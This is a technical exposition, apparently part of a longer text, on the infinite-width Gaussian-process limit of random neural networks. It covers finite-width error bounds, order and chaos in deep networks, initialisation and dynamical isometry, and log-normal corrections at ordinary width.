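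The rule for signs used earlier gives a probability of 1 − arccos(ρ′)/π, which is 0.60 here, that the two outputs have the same sign. The table compares this with the probability for the same inputs in a network with no hidden layer.

| Correlation of inputs | Same sign, no hidden layer | Correlation after one hidden layer | Same sign, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
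| 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

A threshold neuron always gives opposite inputs opposite labels. One ReLU layer removes this constraint, and no pair of inputs has a negative correlation after it. The next section covers what happens when this step repeats through many layers.

### Drawing functions from the kernel

To draw a random function at m chosen inputs without building a network:

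1. Compute the m × m matrix K of output covariances with the recursion.
2. Find a matrix A with AAᵀ = K, usually by Cholesky factorisation. If rounding errors make this fail, add a very small constant to the diagonal of K.
3. Draw m independent standard Gaussian numbers, g, and compute f = Ag. The vector f has covariance K and holds the function's values at the m inputs.
4. For yes-or-no labels, take the signs of f. Repeat from step 3 for further functions.

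For two orthogonal inputs in the example above, with the outputs scaled to variance 1, this gives f₁ = g₁ and f₂ = 0.318g₁ + 0.948g₂.

The prior P(f) of a labelling f is the probability that a Gaussian vector has a given pattern of signs. Closed formulas exist for up to three inputs. For a network with one hidden layer and three mutually orthogonal inputs, the labellings "all positive" and "all negative" each have probability 0.20, and the other six have 0.10 each. A uniform distribution would give each labelling 0.125, so even a network with one hidden layer favours constant functions. For larger sets of inputs, one has to estimate the probabilities by sampling or approximation.

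### Exact Bayesian prediction

Suppose we have m training inputs with targets y, each equal to the function's value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance s². Bayesian prediction weights every function by how well it fits these targets and averages over the prior. For a finite network this is an integral over all the parameters. For the Gaussian process, the prediction at a new input x∗ is a Gaussian with

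$$\text{mean} = k_*^\top (K + s^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \text{variance} = K(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+s^2I)^{-1}k_*,$$

where K is the kernel matrix of the training inputs and k∗ lists the kernel values between x∗ and each of them. In the orthogonal example, one noise-free target of 1 moves the prediction at the other input from 0 to 0.318 and lowers its variance from 1 to 0.90.

The same matrix yields the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the prior assigns to the observed targets:

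$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12\, y^\top (K+s^2I)^{-1}y - \tfrac12\log\det(K+s^2I) - \tfrac{m}{2}\log 2\pi .$$

Solving these equations takes a number of operations proportional to m³, which is fast for hundreds of points but slow for millions. The formulas assume Gaussian noise, so they are not exact for class labels. People often either treat the labels as the numbers −1 and 1 and use the formulas anyway, or approximate the true calculation.

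Matthews and colleagues compared exact predictions from the limit with those of finite Bayesian networks that had three hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each. On one set of 100 points, sampling the finite network took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took seconds. The two agreed closely on five of six small datasets. On the sixth, on the resistance of yacht hulls, their predictions differed and the finite network's were better on average. So 50 neurons per layer can be enough for the limit to be accurate, but they aren't always.

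### How close finite networks are

A bound on the error needs a measure of distance between two distributions. Four are common in this literature.

| Distance | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Kolmogorov | the largest difference in the probability of falling below a threshold |
| Convex | the largest difference in the probability of any convex set of outputs |
| Total variation | the largest difference in the probability of any event |
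| Wasserstein, W_p | the smallest typical distance between paired draws, using the mean p-th power of the distance |

The convex distance is the most useful of these for classification. The output vectors with a given pattern of signs form a convex set, so the distance bounds the absolute error in P(f) for every labelling. However, a bound of 0.001 gives little information about a labelling whose probability is 10^−30, and most labellings of a large set are that rare.

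For a network with one hidden layer, Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, adapt a 2024 result by Basteri and Trevisan that has an explicit constant. With ReLU, the He variance, no biases and a single input, their formula reduces to

$$W_2 \le \sqrt{5q/N},$$

where q is the variance of the output. The error is at most 22% of the output's standard deviation at width 100, and 7% at width 1,000.

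These figures overstate the error in the shape of the distribution. Given the hidden layer, the output is exactly Gaussian, with a variance whose relative fluctuations are of order 1/√N. Upward and downward fluctuations cancel to leading order when we average over networks, which leaves an error of order 1/N. In their survey of earlier bounds, Wiederhold and colleagues list two that reach this faster rate at any depth, by Trevisan (2023) and by Celli and Peccati (2025). Both require a non-degenerate limiting covariance matrix, meaning that no output is determined by the others.

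The error bound also grows with the number of inputs. Under a condition that Wiederhold and colleagues verify for polynomial activations, the W₂ bound for m inputs is of order √(m/N), so it is useful only if N grows at least in proportion to m. Much of the growth with m comes from adding up errors over more inputs. By measuring the error per input instead, they obtain a bound of order 1/√N on the largest error over a whole region. This second bound applies to networks with one hidden layer and polynomial activations, which excludes ReLU and tanh.

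Depth makes the approximation worse. Matthews and colleagues drew 2,000 random ReLU networks at a time and compared their outputs on ten inputs with draws from the limit. The distance between the two distributions shrank as the networks widened, and at a given width it was larger for deeper networks. Celli derives an error of order √(L/N) for a single input to a ReLU network with Gaussian weights and variances that preserve the signal.

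For general activations and weights, Celli proves convergence only if the depth grows no faster than about (log₂ N)^(1/3), which is 2.7 at a width N of one million. The error bound also has very large constants, and with one hidden layer and a single input, one of its several factors is 7 × 2^20, or more than seven million. The bound describes how the error scales, but it is too large to use as an error bar for a network of realistic size.

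### Weights that are not Gaussian

The central limit theorem does not require Gaussian terms, so other weight distributions with the same variance should lead to the same limit, a property called universality. Hanin proved this without giving a rate of convergence. Celli's bounds give a rate of 1/√N. For one input, this rate holds in the Kolmogorov and W₁ distances, and for several inputs it holds in the convex distance under further conditions. The bounds require the weights to have finite moments up to an order that doubles with each layer. For a single input, this order is 20 with one hidden layer and 80 with three.

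In *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026) require only that the hidden-layer weights have a finite third moment. They replace the weights with Gaussian ones of the same mean and variance, one layer at a time, and add up the errors. For a fixed depth and one input, the total error is of order 1/√N in total variation and W₁. However, they assume the activation function has three bounded derivatives, which is true of tanh but not ReLU.

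Universality doesn't extend to the biases or the first-layer weights. Each neuron has only one bias, so the shape of the bias distribution isn't averaged out. A first-layer neuron sums over the n inputs, and n stays fixed as the hidden layers widen. This is also why the probabilities for the three-input threshold neuron described earlier changed when uniform weights replaced Gaussian ones. Giovagnini and colleagues therefore assume both the biases and the first-layer weights are Gaussian. Celli allows other first-layer weights, but the kernel recursion must then start from their actual distribution.

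The weights need not be independent. *Beyond IID weights* (2023) extends the limit to sparse and low-rank weight matrices, again using the theorem for exchangeable variables. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) proves Wasserstein bounds of order 1/√N for architectures that reuse a weight matrix, such as recurrent networks. Convolutional networks also share weights, and a later section derives their kernel.

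### Where the limit fails

**Weights with infinite variance.** Some distributions, such as the Cauchy, have tails so heavy that their variance is infinite. If the weights come from one of these, the largest term in a sum stays comparable to the whole sum however many terms there are, so a few hidden neurons dominate the output. Neal showed that suitably scaled networks of this kind converge to non-Gaussian stable distributions. Heavy tails with finite variance are less of a problem, as the third-moment result shows. Even Gaussian weights can produce infinite variance if the activation function grows too fast.

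If one hidden layer keeps a fixed width k while the others grow, the average over its neurons remains random, and so does the kernel of the next layer. *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) proves that the limit is a deep Gaussian process, in which the output of one Gaussian process is the input to another. In a ReLU network without biases, all k neurons are off for a given input with probability at least 2^−k (1/8 for k = 3), and the output is then exactly zero. The output is therefore not Gaussian, because a Gaussian variable with positive variance has zero probability of being exactly zero.

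**Depth that grows with width.** The limit theorems assume that the depth L is fixed or grows very slowly with the width N. *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random Tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* (Dick, Feischl and Zehetgruber, 2026) cites work by Hanin in which the corrections to the limit depend on the ratio L/N. A network of width 1,000 can therefore be close to its limit at depth 5 and far from it at depth 500. The section on networks of ordinary width calculates these corrections.

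**Training sets that grow with width.** The prior can be nearly Gaussian while Bayesian predictions from it are not, because conditioning on many data points can select networks that are rare under the prior. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, derive the Gaussian process for large width and a limited number of training points. In the Gaussian process, the kernel does not depend on the targets, but when width and the number of training points grow in proportion, the kernel adapts to them, which is a form of feature learning.

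## Following two inputs through many layers

The kernel recursion gives the covariance of two inputs in one layer from their covariance in the previous layer. Repeating it over many layers shows that a deep random network may give almost every input the same output, or give even similar inputs unrelated outputs, depending on σ_w² and σ_b².

### The correlation map

Signal sizes settle faster than correlations. In simulated tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* found that the mean squared pre-activation reached its steady value q* within about four layers, while correlations took about 20. It is therefore reasonable to assume that both inputs already have size q* and to follow only their correlation C. Dividing the kernel recursion by q* gives the correlation map:

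$$C_{\ell+1} = f(C_\ell) = \frac{\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)\phi(u')] + \sigma_b^2}{q^*},$$

where u and u′ are Gaussian with variance q* and correlation C_ℓ.

Identical inputs stay identical, so f(1) = 1. What happens to inputs that are merely close depends on the slope of f at that point. Let δ_j be the small difference between the two inputs' pre-activations at neuron j. The activation function turns it into φ′(z_j)δ_j, and the biases cancel because both inputs receive the same ones. The difference at neuron i of the next layer is then the sum of W_ijφ′(z_j)δ_j over j. Squaring this and averaging over the weights gives

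$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta_i^{(\ell+1)})^2\big] = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\phi'(z_j)^2\,\delta_j^2 .$$

In a very wide network, a small difference in a random direction is independent of the signal, so the right-hand side is the mean of δ_j² multiplied by

$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,\zeta)^2\big], \qquad \zeta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

Each layer multiplies a small squared distance between two inputs by the growth factor χ₁. The squared distance per neuron equals 2q*(1 − C), so each layer also multiplies a small 1 − C by χ₁, which makes χ₁ the slope of f at 1.

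### Order, chaos and the edge between them

If χ₁ < 1, nearby inputs move together as depth grows, and the network is in the ordered phase. If χ₁ > 1, they move apart until their correlation reaches some limit c* below 1, which is the chaotic phase. The edge of chaos is the line χ₁ = 1. To find it, choose a steady signal q* and solve for the two variances:

$$\sigma_w^2 = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\zeta)^2]}, \qquad \sigma_b^2 = q^* - \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(\sqrt{q^*}\zeta)^2].$$

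In the tanh phase diagram, with σ_w² on the horizontal axis and σ_b² on the vertical, the edge between the ordered and chaotic phases starts at (1, 0), where the steady signal is zero and the network is effectively linear. The edge stays close to the horizontal axis at first, passing through (1.05, 0.00002), then rises through (1.76, 0.05), (1.95, 0.09) and (2, 0.104). The ordered phase lies above and to the left of the edge, because biases add the same amount to both inputs and so make them more similar. The chaotic phase lies below and to the right.

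With tanh, the standard initialisation rules fall in different places on this diagram. LeCun's rule is at the start of the edge. The He rule, at (2, 0), is chaotic with χ₁ = 1.10, and PyTorch's default is deep in the ordered phase with χ₁ close to 1/3. Wu and colleagues used (2.025, 0.111), which is on the edge.

The table follows a horizontal line across the diagram at σ_b² = 0.05. Its last column, the depth scale, is explained below.

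| σ_w² | q* | χ₁ | Limiting correlation | Depth scale (layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 1 | 16 |
| 1.76 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 2.5 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 0.45 | 12 |

For ReLU, the mean squared slope is one half, so χ₁ = σ_w²/2. The edge therefore requires σ_w² = 2, where the signal stays finite only if there are no biases. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, point out that this single point is the He rule, which its inventors derived by considering the size of one signal rather than pairs of inputs.

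For GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, Caesar finds that the steady signal is unstable along the part of the edge where q* is small. The signal in a deep network initialised there drifts to large values, and the network then behaves like a ReLU network. For the sigmoid and softplus functions, which are nonzero at zero, no point on the edge has a valid bias variance.

### How fast correlations reach their limit

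Away from the edge, the distance between the correlation and its limit shrinks by a nearly constant factor per layer. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, express this as a depth scale ξ:

$$|C_\ell - c^*| \sim e^{-\ell/\xi}, \qquad \xi = -\frac{1}{\ln f'(c^*)}, \qquad f'(C) = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(u)\phi'(u')].$$

In the ordered phase, c* = 1, so ξ = −1/ln χ₁. At the edge, χ₁ = 1 and ξ is infinite. The correlation still tends to 1 there, but more slowly than any exponential.

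For ReLU under the He rule, the map is the formula derived in the last section. The correlation between two orthogonal inputs rises from 0 to 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. The table continues this example and compares it with two tanh networks that also start from a correlation of 0.

| Layers | ReLU, on the edge (2, 0) | tanh, on the edge (1.76, 0.05) | tanh, ordered (1, 0.05) |
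|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.94 | 1 − 10⁻¹² |

After three layers, the ReLU network and the ordered tanh network look alike. After 100 layers, the representations of the two inputs are still measurably different in the ReLU network but nearly identical in the ordered tanh network.

Hayou and colleagues proved that on the edge 1 − C falls as 9π²/(2ℓ²) for ReLU, but only as 1/ℓ for smooth functions such as tanh. Fernandez Sarmiento (2026) explains in *Dropout Universality* how the kink in ReLU causes this difference. Two nearly identical signals differ by an amount of order √(1 − C), so they fall on opposite sides of zero in a fraction of neurons of the same order. Among those neurons, the mean squared difference that the kink creates is of order 1 − C. Multiplying the two gives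 a correction of order (1 − C)^(3/2), which for small 1 − C is larger than the (1 − C)² correction of a smooth function, so each ReLU layer draws the inputs together faster.

For a smooth function, write ε = 1 − C. On the edge, the map to second order is

$$\varepsilon_{\ell+1} = \varepsilon_\ell - \kappa\,\varepsilon_\ell^2, \qquad \kappa = \tfrac12\sigma_w^2 q^*\,\mathbb{E}[\phi''(\sqrt{q^*}\zeta)^2],$$

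and so ε_ℓ ≈ ε₀/(1 + κε₀ℓ). Once κε₀ℓ is large, this is close to 1/(κℓ) whatever ε₀ was. Pairs of inputs that started with quite different similarities end up with nearly the same one, an effect that Caesar calls compression.

### What the random function looks like

Hayou and colleagues drew random networks with 20 layers of 300 neurons and plotted their outputs over a square of inputs. The surface was almost flat in the ordered phase and varied sharply in the chaotic phase. In the limit of infinite width and depth, the chaotic function is discontinuous everywhere, because any two distinct inputs end up with the same correlation c*, however close they were.

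Sending a circle of inputs through the network also shows the difference. Each layer stretches every short piece of the curve by a factor of √χ₁. At χ₁ = 1.13, the curve becomes about 23 times longer over 50 layers. Stretching alone would make the circle longer and flatter, but in a chaotic tanh network the nonlinearity also adds new bends in every layer. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* derives how the two effects balance. Curvature settles at a fixed positive value while length grows exponentially, so the curve folds over itself more and more. With only one hidden layer of saturating neurons, the curve's length (scaled for the width N) can grow no faster than √N, whatever the weights.

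For yes-or-no labels, the phases give very different priors P(f). In the ordered phase, nearly all the probability goes to the two constant labellings. In a chaotic tanh network without biases, the limiting correlation is 0, so at great depth the outputs at different inputs become independent. Every labelling then becomes equally likely (apart from the constraint that opposite inputs get opposite labels), so simple labellings are no more likely than complex ones. With biases, the limit is in between. For example, at σ_w² = 2.5 and σ_b² = 0.05, any two inputs get the same label with probability 0.65.

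Deep ReLU networks are biased towards giving every input the same label, even at the edge of chaos. Two orthogonal inputs get the same label with probability 0.60 after one hidden layer, 0.84 after ten and 0.97 after 100. Depth alone therefore strengthens the bias towards constant functions seen in the one-layer example.

### Gradients follow the same factor

In the backward recursion derived earlier, each layer multiplies the mean squared gradient by χ₁ when widths are equal and the signal is steady. The same factor appears in both directions because a small change in a layer's pre-activations passes forward through the same slopes and weights that a gradient passes back through.

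Gradients therefore vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. Over 100 layers, the squared gradient shrinks by a factor of about 10¹² at the first setting in the table of phases and grows about 300,000-fold at the last. The derivation treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, although they are the same. Schoenholz and colleagues checked the result on random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons, using the loss on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The gradients changed exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at rates close to the prediction except near the edge, where finite width mattered.

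### Does the depth scale predict which networks train?

Schoenholz and colleagues proposed that a network can learn only if information about its inputs reaches the output and information about the loss reaches the early layers. The network's depth should then not be much larger than ξ.

They trained tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers, with σ_w² from 1 to 4 and σ_b² = 0.05, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They chose the learning rates by grid search, using 10⁻³ for SGD up to about 200 layers and 10⁻⁴ for deeper networks. They mapped training accuracy against depth and σ_w². Networks shallower than about 6ξ trained, and those nearer the edge trained faster. This depth limit held for both datasets, for training runs of 200 to 14,000 steps, and for two optimisers. Successful networks fitted the training data perfectly and reached test accuracies of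 98% on MNIST and 55% on CIFAR-10.

For the settings in the table of phases, this rule gives maximum depths, in layers, of about 22, 95, unlimited and 71. The factor of six is empirical and has no derivation. After six depth scales, the difference between two inputs has shrunk about 400-fold. Schoenholz and colleagues judged the fit by drawing the curve over their accuracy maps, so their result is better evidence for an approximate boundary than for a precise constant.

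A further test used dropout, which randomly switches off some activations during training. With separate dropout masks, even two copies of the same input become different, so a correlation of 1 is no longer a fixed point and ξ is finite everywhere. Gradient sizes can still be stable, so dropout can be used to test whether correlations or gradient sizes limit training. Switching off only 1% of activations limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and this limit followed the correlation depth scale ξ.

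Fernandez Sarmiento has since worked out how this depth scale depends on dropout. On the edge, it falls as h^(−1/2) for smooth activations and h^(−1/3) for kinked ones, where h is the amount by which dropout in one layer lowers the correlation between identical inputs. For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05 with 1% dropout, the formula gives a depth scale of 12 or 13 layers and so a limit of about 75 layers, roughly in line with the earlier experiment. Fernandez Sarmiento uses the theory to argue for concentrating dropout near the input. This improved fully connected networks most consistently and transformers less.

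Hayou and colleagues compared activation functions in networks with 200 layers of 300 neurons, trained for 100 epochs. On MNIST, every network with an ordered initialisation stayed at about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. When initialised on the edge of chaos, ReLU networks reached 93.6%, tanh networks 97.2%, and networks with ELU, a smooth version of ReLU, 97.6%. The gap was larger after ten epochs, when ReLU had reached 67% and ELU 96%. This ranking agrees with the finding that networks with smooth activation functions lose information more slowly, though activation functions differ in other ways that also affect training.

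### Where on the edge to start

The edge is a single condition on σ_w² and σ_b², so it leaves a curve of possible values. For tanh, moving along this curve to larger variances raises q* and pushes more neurons into the flat parts of the function. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) found that training slowed when the variances were too large, even though χ₁ stayed at 1. Smaller variances make the network nearly linear at initialisation, which preserves the similarity between inputs well but leaves the signal very small.

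Hayou and colleagues suggest choosing the point where 1/κ is about equal to the depth. For tanh this gives a bias standard deviation of 0.071 at 30 layers and 0.022 at 200, close to the best values they found by search, 0.080 and 0.020. Caesar measured how much information about the similarity of inputs survives in random networks, and found that this information begins to fall when κL reaches about 2. Taking κL = 2 as the limit gives q* = 0.31 for 32 layers and 0.14 for 96.

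Caesar then trained 100 tanh networks per rule on MNIST for two epochs, each with 64 neurons per layer. The networks in the edge-of-chaos row use the point chosen for each depth, with the first layer adjusted so that the signal starts at q*.

| Initialisation | Accuracy, 32 layers | Accuracy, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| LeCun | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| He | 93.9% | 56.7% |
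| Edge of chaos | 95.1% | 89.3% |

PyTorch's default has a depth scale of about one layer, so its failure at both depths is expected. The results for 96 layers are harder to reconcile with the rule of six depth scales. LeCun's rule is at the end of the edge, and the He rule has a depth scale of about 22 layers for tanh, which should allow depths of around 130 layers. But these networks are deeper than they are wide, so random variation between layers, which the infinite-width theory ignores, becomes important. This variation also moves the edge slightly, as the next section explains.

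### Dynamical isometry

The condition χ₁ = 1 keeps gradients stable only on average. A small change dx in the input changes the network's final activations by J dx, where the matrix J is the input–output Jacobian. The singular values of J are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. Their mean square is χ₁^L, which is 1 at any depth L when χ₁ = 1. Even then, a few directions can grow enormously while most shrink to almost nothing. Dynamical isometry is the stronger condition that all the singular values are close to 1.

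*Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) calculates the whole distribution of singular values for very wide networks. It compares Gaussian weights with orthogonal ones, where each weight matrix is σ_w times a random rotation, possibly with a reflection. In place of tanh, it analyses the simpler hard tanh, which equals its input between −1 and 1 and is flat outside. Let p be the fraction of neurons where the slope is 1. On the edge, the variance of the squared singular values at large depth is as follows.

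| Activation | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | L | 0 |
| ReLU (p = 1/2) | 2L | L |
| Hard tanh | L/p | L(1 − p)/p |

Each layer adds 1 to the variance if its weights are Gaussian and nothing if they are orthogonal, because a rotation stretches all directions equally. The activation function adds another (1 − p)/p per layer, since it deletes the directions that belong to flat neurons. No choice of σ_w² and σ_b² removes the contribution of Gaussian weights. In a ReLU network, half the neurons are always flat, so even orthogonal weights cannot achieve isometry. With hard tanh, a smaller steady signal brings p closer to 1. At 200 layers, q* = 0.13 gives p = 0.995 and a variance of about 1 with orthogonal weights, compared with 201 with Gaussian ones.

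Pennington and colleagues tested this by training networks with 200 layers of 400 neurons on CIFAR-10. The ReLU networks started very close to the edge, and the others started on it. Orthogonal tanh networks with σ_w² = 1.05 learned several orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks with each of four optimisers, using tuned learning rates. At σ_w² = 2, where more tanh neurons are saturated, orthogonal weights made little difference, as the theory predicts. A small nonzero q*, rather than perfect isometry, gave the fastest learning and the best test accuracy. It also kept the singular values close together for longer during training.

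Caesar's experiments show a similar benefit in narrow networks. At 96 layers, the choice of weight matrix mattered more than the choice of variance. Replacing Gaussian weights with orthogonal ones at σ_w² = 1 raised accuracy from 71.3% to 94.3%, and the chosen point on the edge gave 95.5%.

### Shaped activations

One can alter the activation function to suit the network's depth instead of choosing variances for a given function. Deep Kernel Shaping (Martens and colleagues, 2021) transforms an activation function so that the correlation map of the whole network stays well behaved. *Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (Zhang, Botev and Martens, 2022) adapted this method to ReLU-like functions. Both aimed to train deep networks without skip connections, and Deep Kernel Shaping also avoided normalisation layers.

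The leaky ReLU shows how shaping works. With slope a for negative inputs, it equals az + (1 − a)ReLU(z). Substituting this into the kernel recursion, with σ_w² = 2/(1 + a²) and no biases, gives

$$C_{\ell+1} = C_\ell + \frac{(1-a)^2}{1+a^2}\,\big(f_{\text{ReLU}}(C_\ell) - C_\ell\big).$$

Each layer changes the correlation by only a fraction of the amount that a ReLU layer would. With a = 0.8 the fraction is 0.024, so 41 layers change the correlation about as much as one ReLU layer. Orthogonal inputs then reach a correlation of about 0.47 after 100 layers, compared with 0.996 for ReLU. The drawback is that each layer is almost linear at initialisation.

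In Caesar's 96-layer networks, ReLU with the He rule reached 49.1%. A leaky ReLU with its slope matched to the depth and a small width correction reached 92.5% among the 79 of 100 networks that did not diverge. At a third of the learning rate, all 100 trained and averaged 91.1%. An ordinary leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01 did no better than 50.5%, so the gain comes from fitting the slope to the depth.

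### Skip connections and normalisation

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. Hayou and colleagues analyse a simple version with ReLU and no biases, in which each layer computes z + Wφ(z). If the weights have variance σ_w²/N, each layer multiplies the signal by 1 + σ_w²/2 and moves the correlation by a fraction of the ReLU step:

$$C_{\ell+1} = C_\ell + \frac{\sigma_w^2/2}{1+\sigma_w^2/2}\,\big(f_{\text{ReLU}}(C_\ell) - C_\ell\big).$$

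This has the same form as the shaped leaky ReLU, and the correlation approaches 1 at a polynomial rate for every positive σ_w², so σ_w² needs no fine-tuning to achieve this. The size of the signal must still be controlled, because at σ_w² = 2, where the fraction is 1/2, it doubles in every layer. Setting σ_w² = 2/L keeps the total growth below a factor of e, and all L layers together then change the correlation about as much as one ordinary ReLU layer.

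Normalisation prevents the signal from vanishing or exploding but does not by itself put the network at the edge of chaos. If a network without biases rescales the pre-activations of each layer to a mean square of 1, the weight variance cancels out and the growth factor becomes E[φ′(ζ)²]/E[φ(ζ)²]. This is exactly 1 for ReLU but about 1.18 for tanh, so the normalised tanh network is chaotic whatever σ_w² is.

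Batch normalisation adjusts each neuron using its mean and variance over a batch of examples, so the output for one input depends on the others in the batch, and a map for two inputs no longer describes the network completely. Hayou and colleagues tested it on MNIST in 200-layer networks without skip connections. Adding it to an edge-of-chaos initialisation lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 93.1% for ReLU, from 97.6% to 93.4% for ELU, and from 97.2% to 10.7% for tanh. They suggest that the first training step changes the normalisation parameters and so destroys the balance of the gradients.

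## Correcting the results for networks of ordinary width

The variance map and the correlation map replace an average over a layer's N neurons with an expectation. In a real layer, the average differs from that expectation by a relative error of order 1/√N, and this error varies from layer to layer. The error from a single layer is small at ordinary widths, but the errors compound multiplicatively across the L layers of a deep network. How far a network departs from the infinite-width predictions therefore depends on L/N, the ratio of depth to width.

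### A random walk in the size of the signal

Take a ReLU network with σ_w² = 2, no biases and L hidden layers of width N. Let Q_ℓ be the variance of the pre-activations in layer ℓ of one particular network, given the activations in the layer before. The pre-activations are then exactly Gaussian, so z_j = √Q_ℓ ζ_j with independent standard Gaussian ζ_j, and the next layer has variance

$$Q_{\ell+1} = Q_\ell A_\ell, \qquad A_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\zeta_j)^2 .$$

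Each term of the sum has mean 1 and mean square 4 × 3/2 = 6, hence variance 5. The factor A_ℓ has mean 1 and variance 5/N. Write it as 1 + ε and expand the logarithm, ln(1 + ε) ≈ ε − ε²/2. The logarithm of the signal then changes in each layer by a random step with mean −5/(2N) and variance 5/N. The steps are independent, so after L layers

$$\ln\frac{Q_{L+1}}{Q_1} \approx \mathcal{N}\!\left(-\tfrac{\beta}{2},\,\beta\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{5L}{N}.$$

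A variable whose logarithm is Gaussian has a log-normal distribution. Here its median is e^(−β/2), while its mean stays at 1 because every factor has mean 1.

At N = 100 and L = 50, β is 2.5 and the typical squared signal falls to 0.29 of its starting value. In half of these networks, the squared signal ends between 0.10 and 0.83 of that value, and only about one in five exceeds the mean. The 5% of networks with the largest signals contribute nearly half of the mean. The He rule does preserve the mean squared signal, as it was derived to do, but in most networks of this shape the squared signal is much smaller than the mean.

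These fluctuations carry over to the output. The kurtosis, the mean fourth power divided by the square of the mean square, is 3 for a Gaussian and exactly 3(1 + 5/N)^L for this network's output.

| Width N | Depth L | L/N | Typical squared signal | Kurtosis of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 3.08 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 36 |
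| 64 | 96 | 1.5 | 0.02 | 4,100 |

The third and fourth rows are almost the same, even though their widths differ tenfold. A ReLU network needs a width of about 24 times its depth to keep the typical signal within 10% of the mean.

These numbers also matter when checking a theory by simulation. At N = 64 and L = 96, estimating the mean of Q to within 10% takes about 137,000 random networks, while estimating the mean of ln Q to within 0.1 takes about 750. A small simulation will usually miss the rare large values of Q, so its estimate of the mean will be too low.

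*Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) proves the log-normal law for products of random matrices, including those in ReLU networks. When the widths differ, 5L/N becomes 5 Σ 1/n_i, so one layer of 10 neurons contributes as much to the sum as ten layers of 100. For a linear network, the 5 becomes a 2. The shape of the weight distribution hardly matters, because it affects β only through the fourth moment of the first layer's weights, in a term of order 1/n₁.

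Hanin and Nica were mainly interested in gradients. In a ReLU network, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input is a product of weight matrices and diagonal matrices that switch neurons on or off. The switches depend on the weights, which could complicate the calculation. But because the weights are symmetric about zero, flipping their signs at random leaves the network's distribution unchanged and makes each switch behave like an independent fair coin flip. The squared length of a gradient then follows the same log-normal law as the signal. At L/N = 0.5, gradients are typically well below their mean and vary widely between networks, even though the growth factor χ₁ is exactly 1.

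The same work explains why theories that take width and depth to infinity one after the other miss this effect. If the width goes to infinity first, every factor A_ℓ tends to 1 and the fluctuations disappear. If the depth goes to infinity at a fixed width, the typical signal falls to zero. A log-normal distribution of finite spread remains only when both grow together, with L/N approaching a positive constant.

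### Expanding in powers of 1/N

For activation functions that have no exact solution, one can treat the departure from the Gaussian process as a series in 1/N. With one hidden layer the leading correction has a simple shape. Antognini (2019), in *Finite size corrections for neural network Gaussian processes*, found that the output density is a Gaussian multiplied by a small correction proportional to the fourth Hermite polynomial. For an output x scaled to variance 1,

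$$p(x) \approx \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left[1 + \frac{k}{24}\,(x^4 - 6x^2 + 3)\right],$$

where k is the kurtosis minus 3, which is 15/N for the ReLU network above with L = 1. The correction moves probability towards zero and into the tails beyond 2.3 standard deviations. At N = 128, the bottom of the range of widths that Antognini describes as usual in practice, it raises the density at zero by 1.5%.

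Deeper networks need a recursion. In any network, the signal in the next layer equals the variance map F applied to the current one, plus noise from averaging over N neurons. Linearising F around the infinite-width signal q gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(Q_{\ell+1}) \approx \frac{\sigma_w^4}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q}\,\zeta)^2\big] + F'(q)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Q_\ell).$$

This variance is one third of the fourth cumulant of a pre-activation z, E[z⁴] − 3E[z²]², which is zero for a Gaussian. Sho Yaida first obtained a recursion of this kind in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* (2019), using methods from theoretical physics. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* extended the approach to gradients and training.

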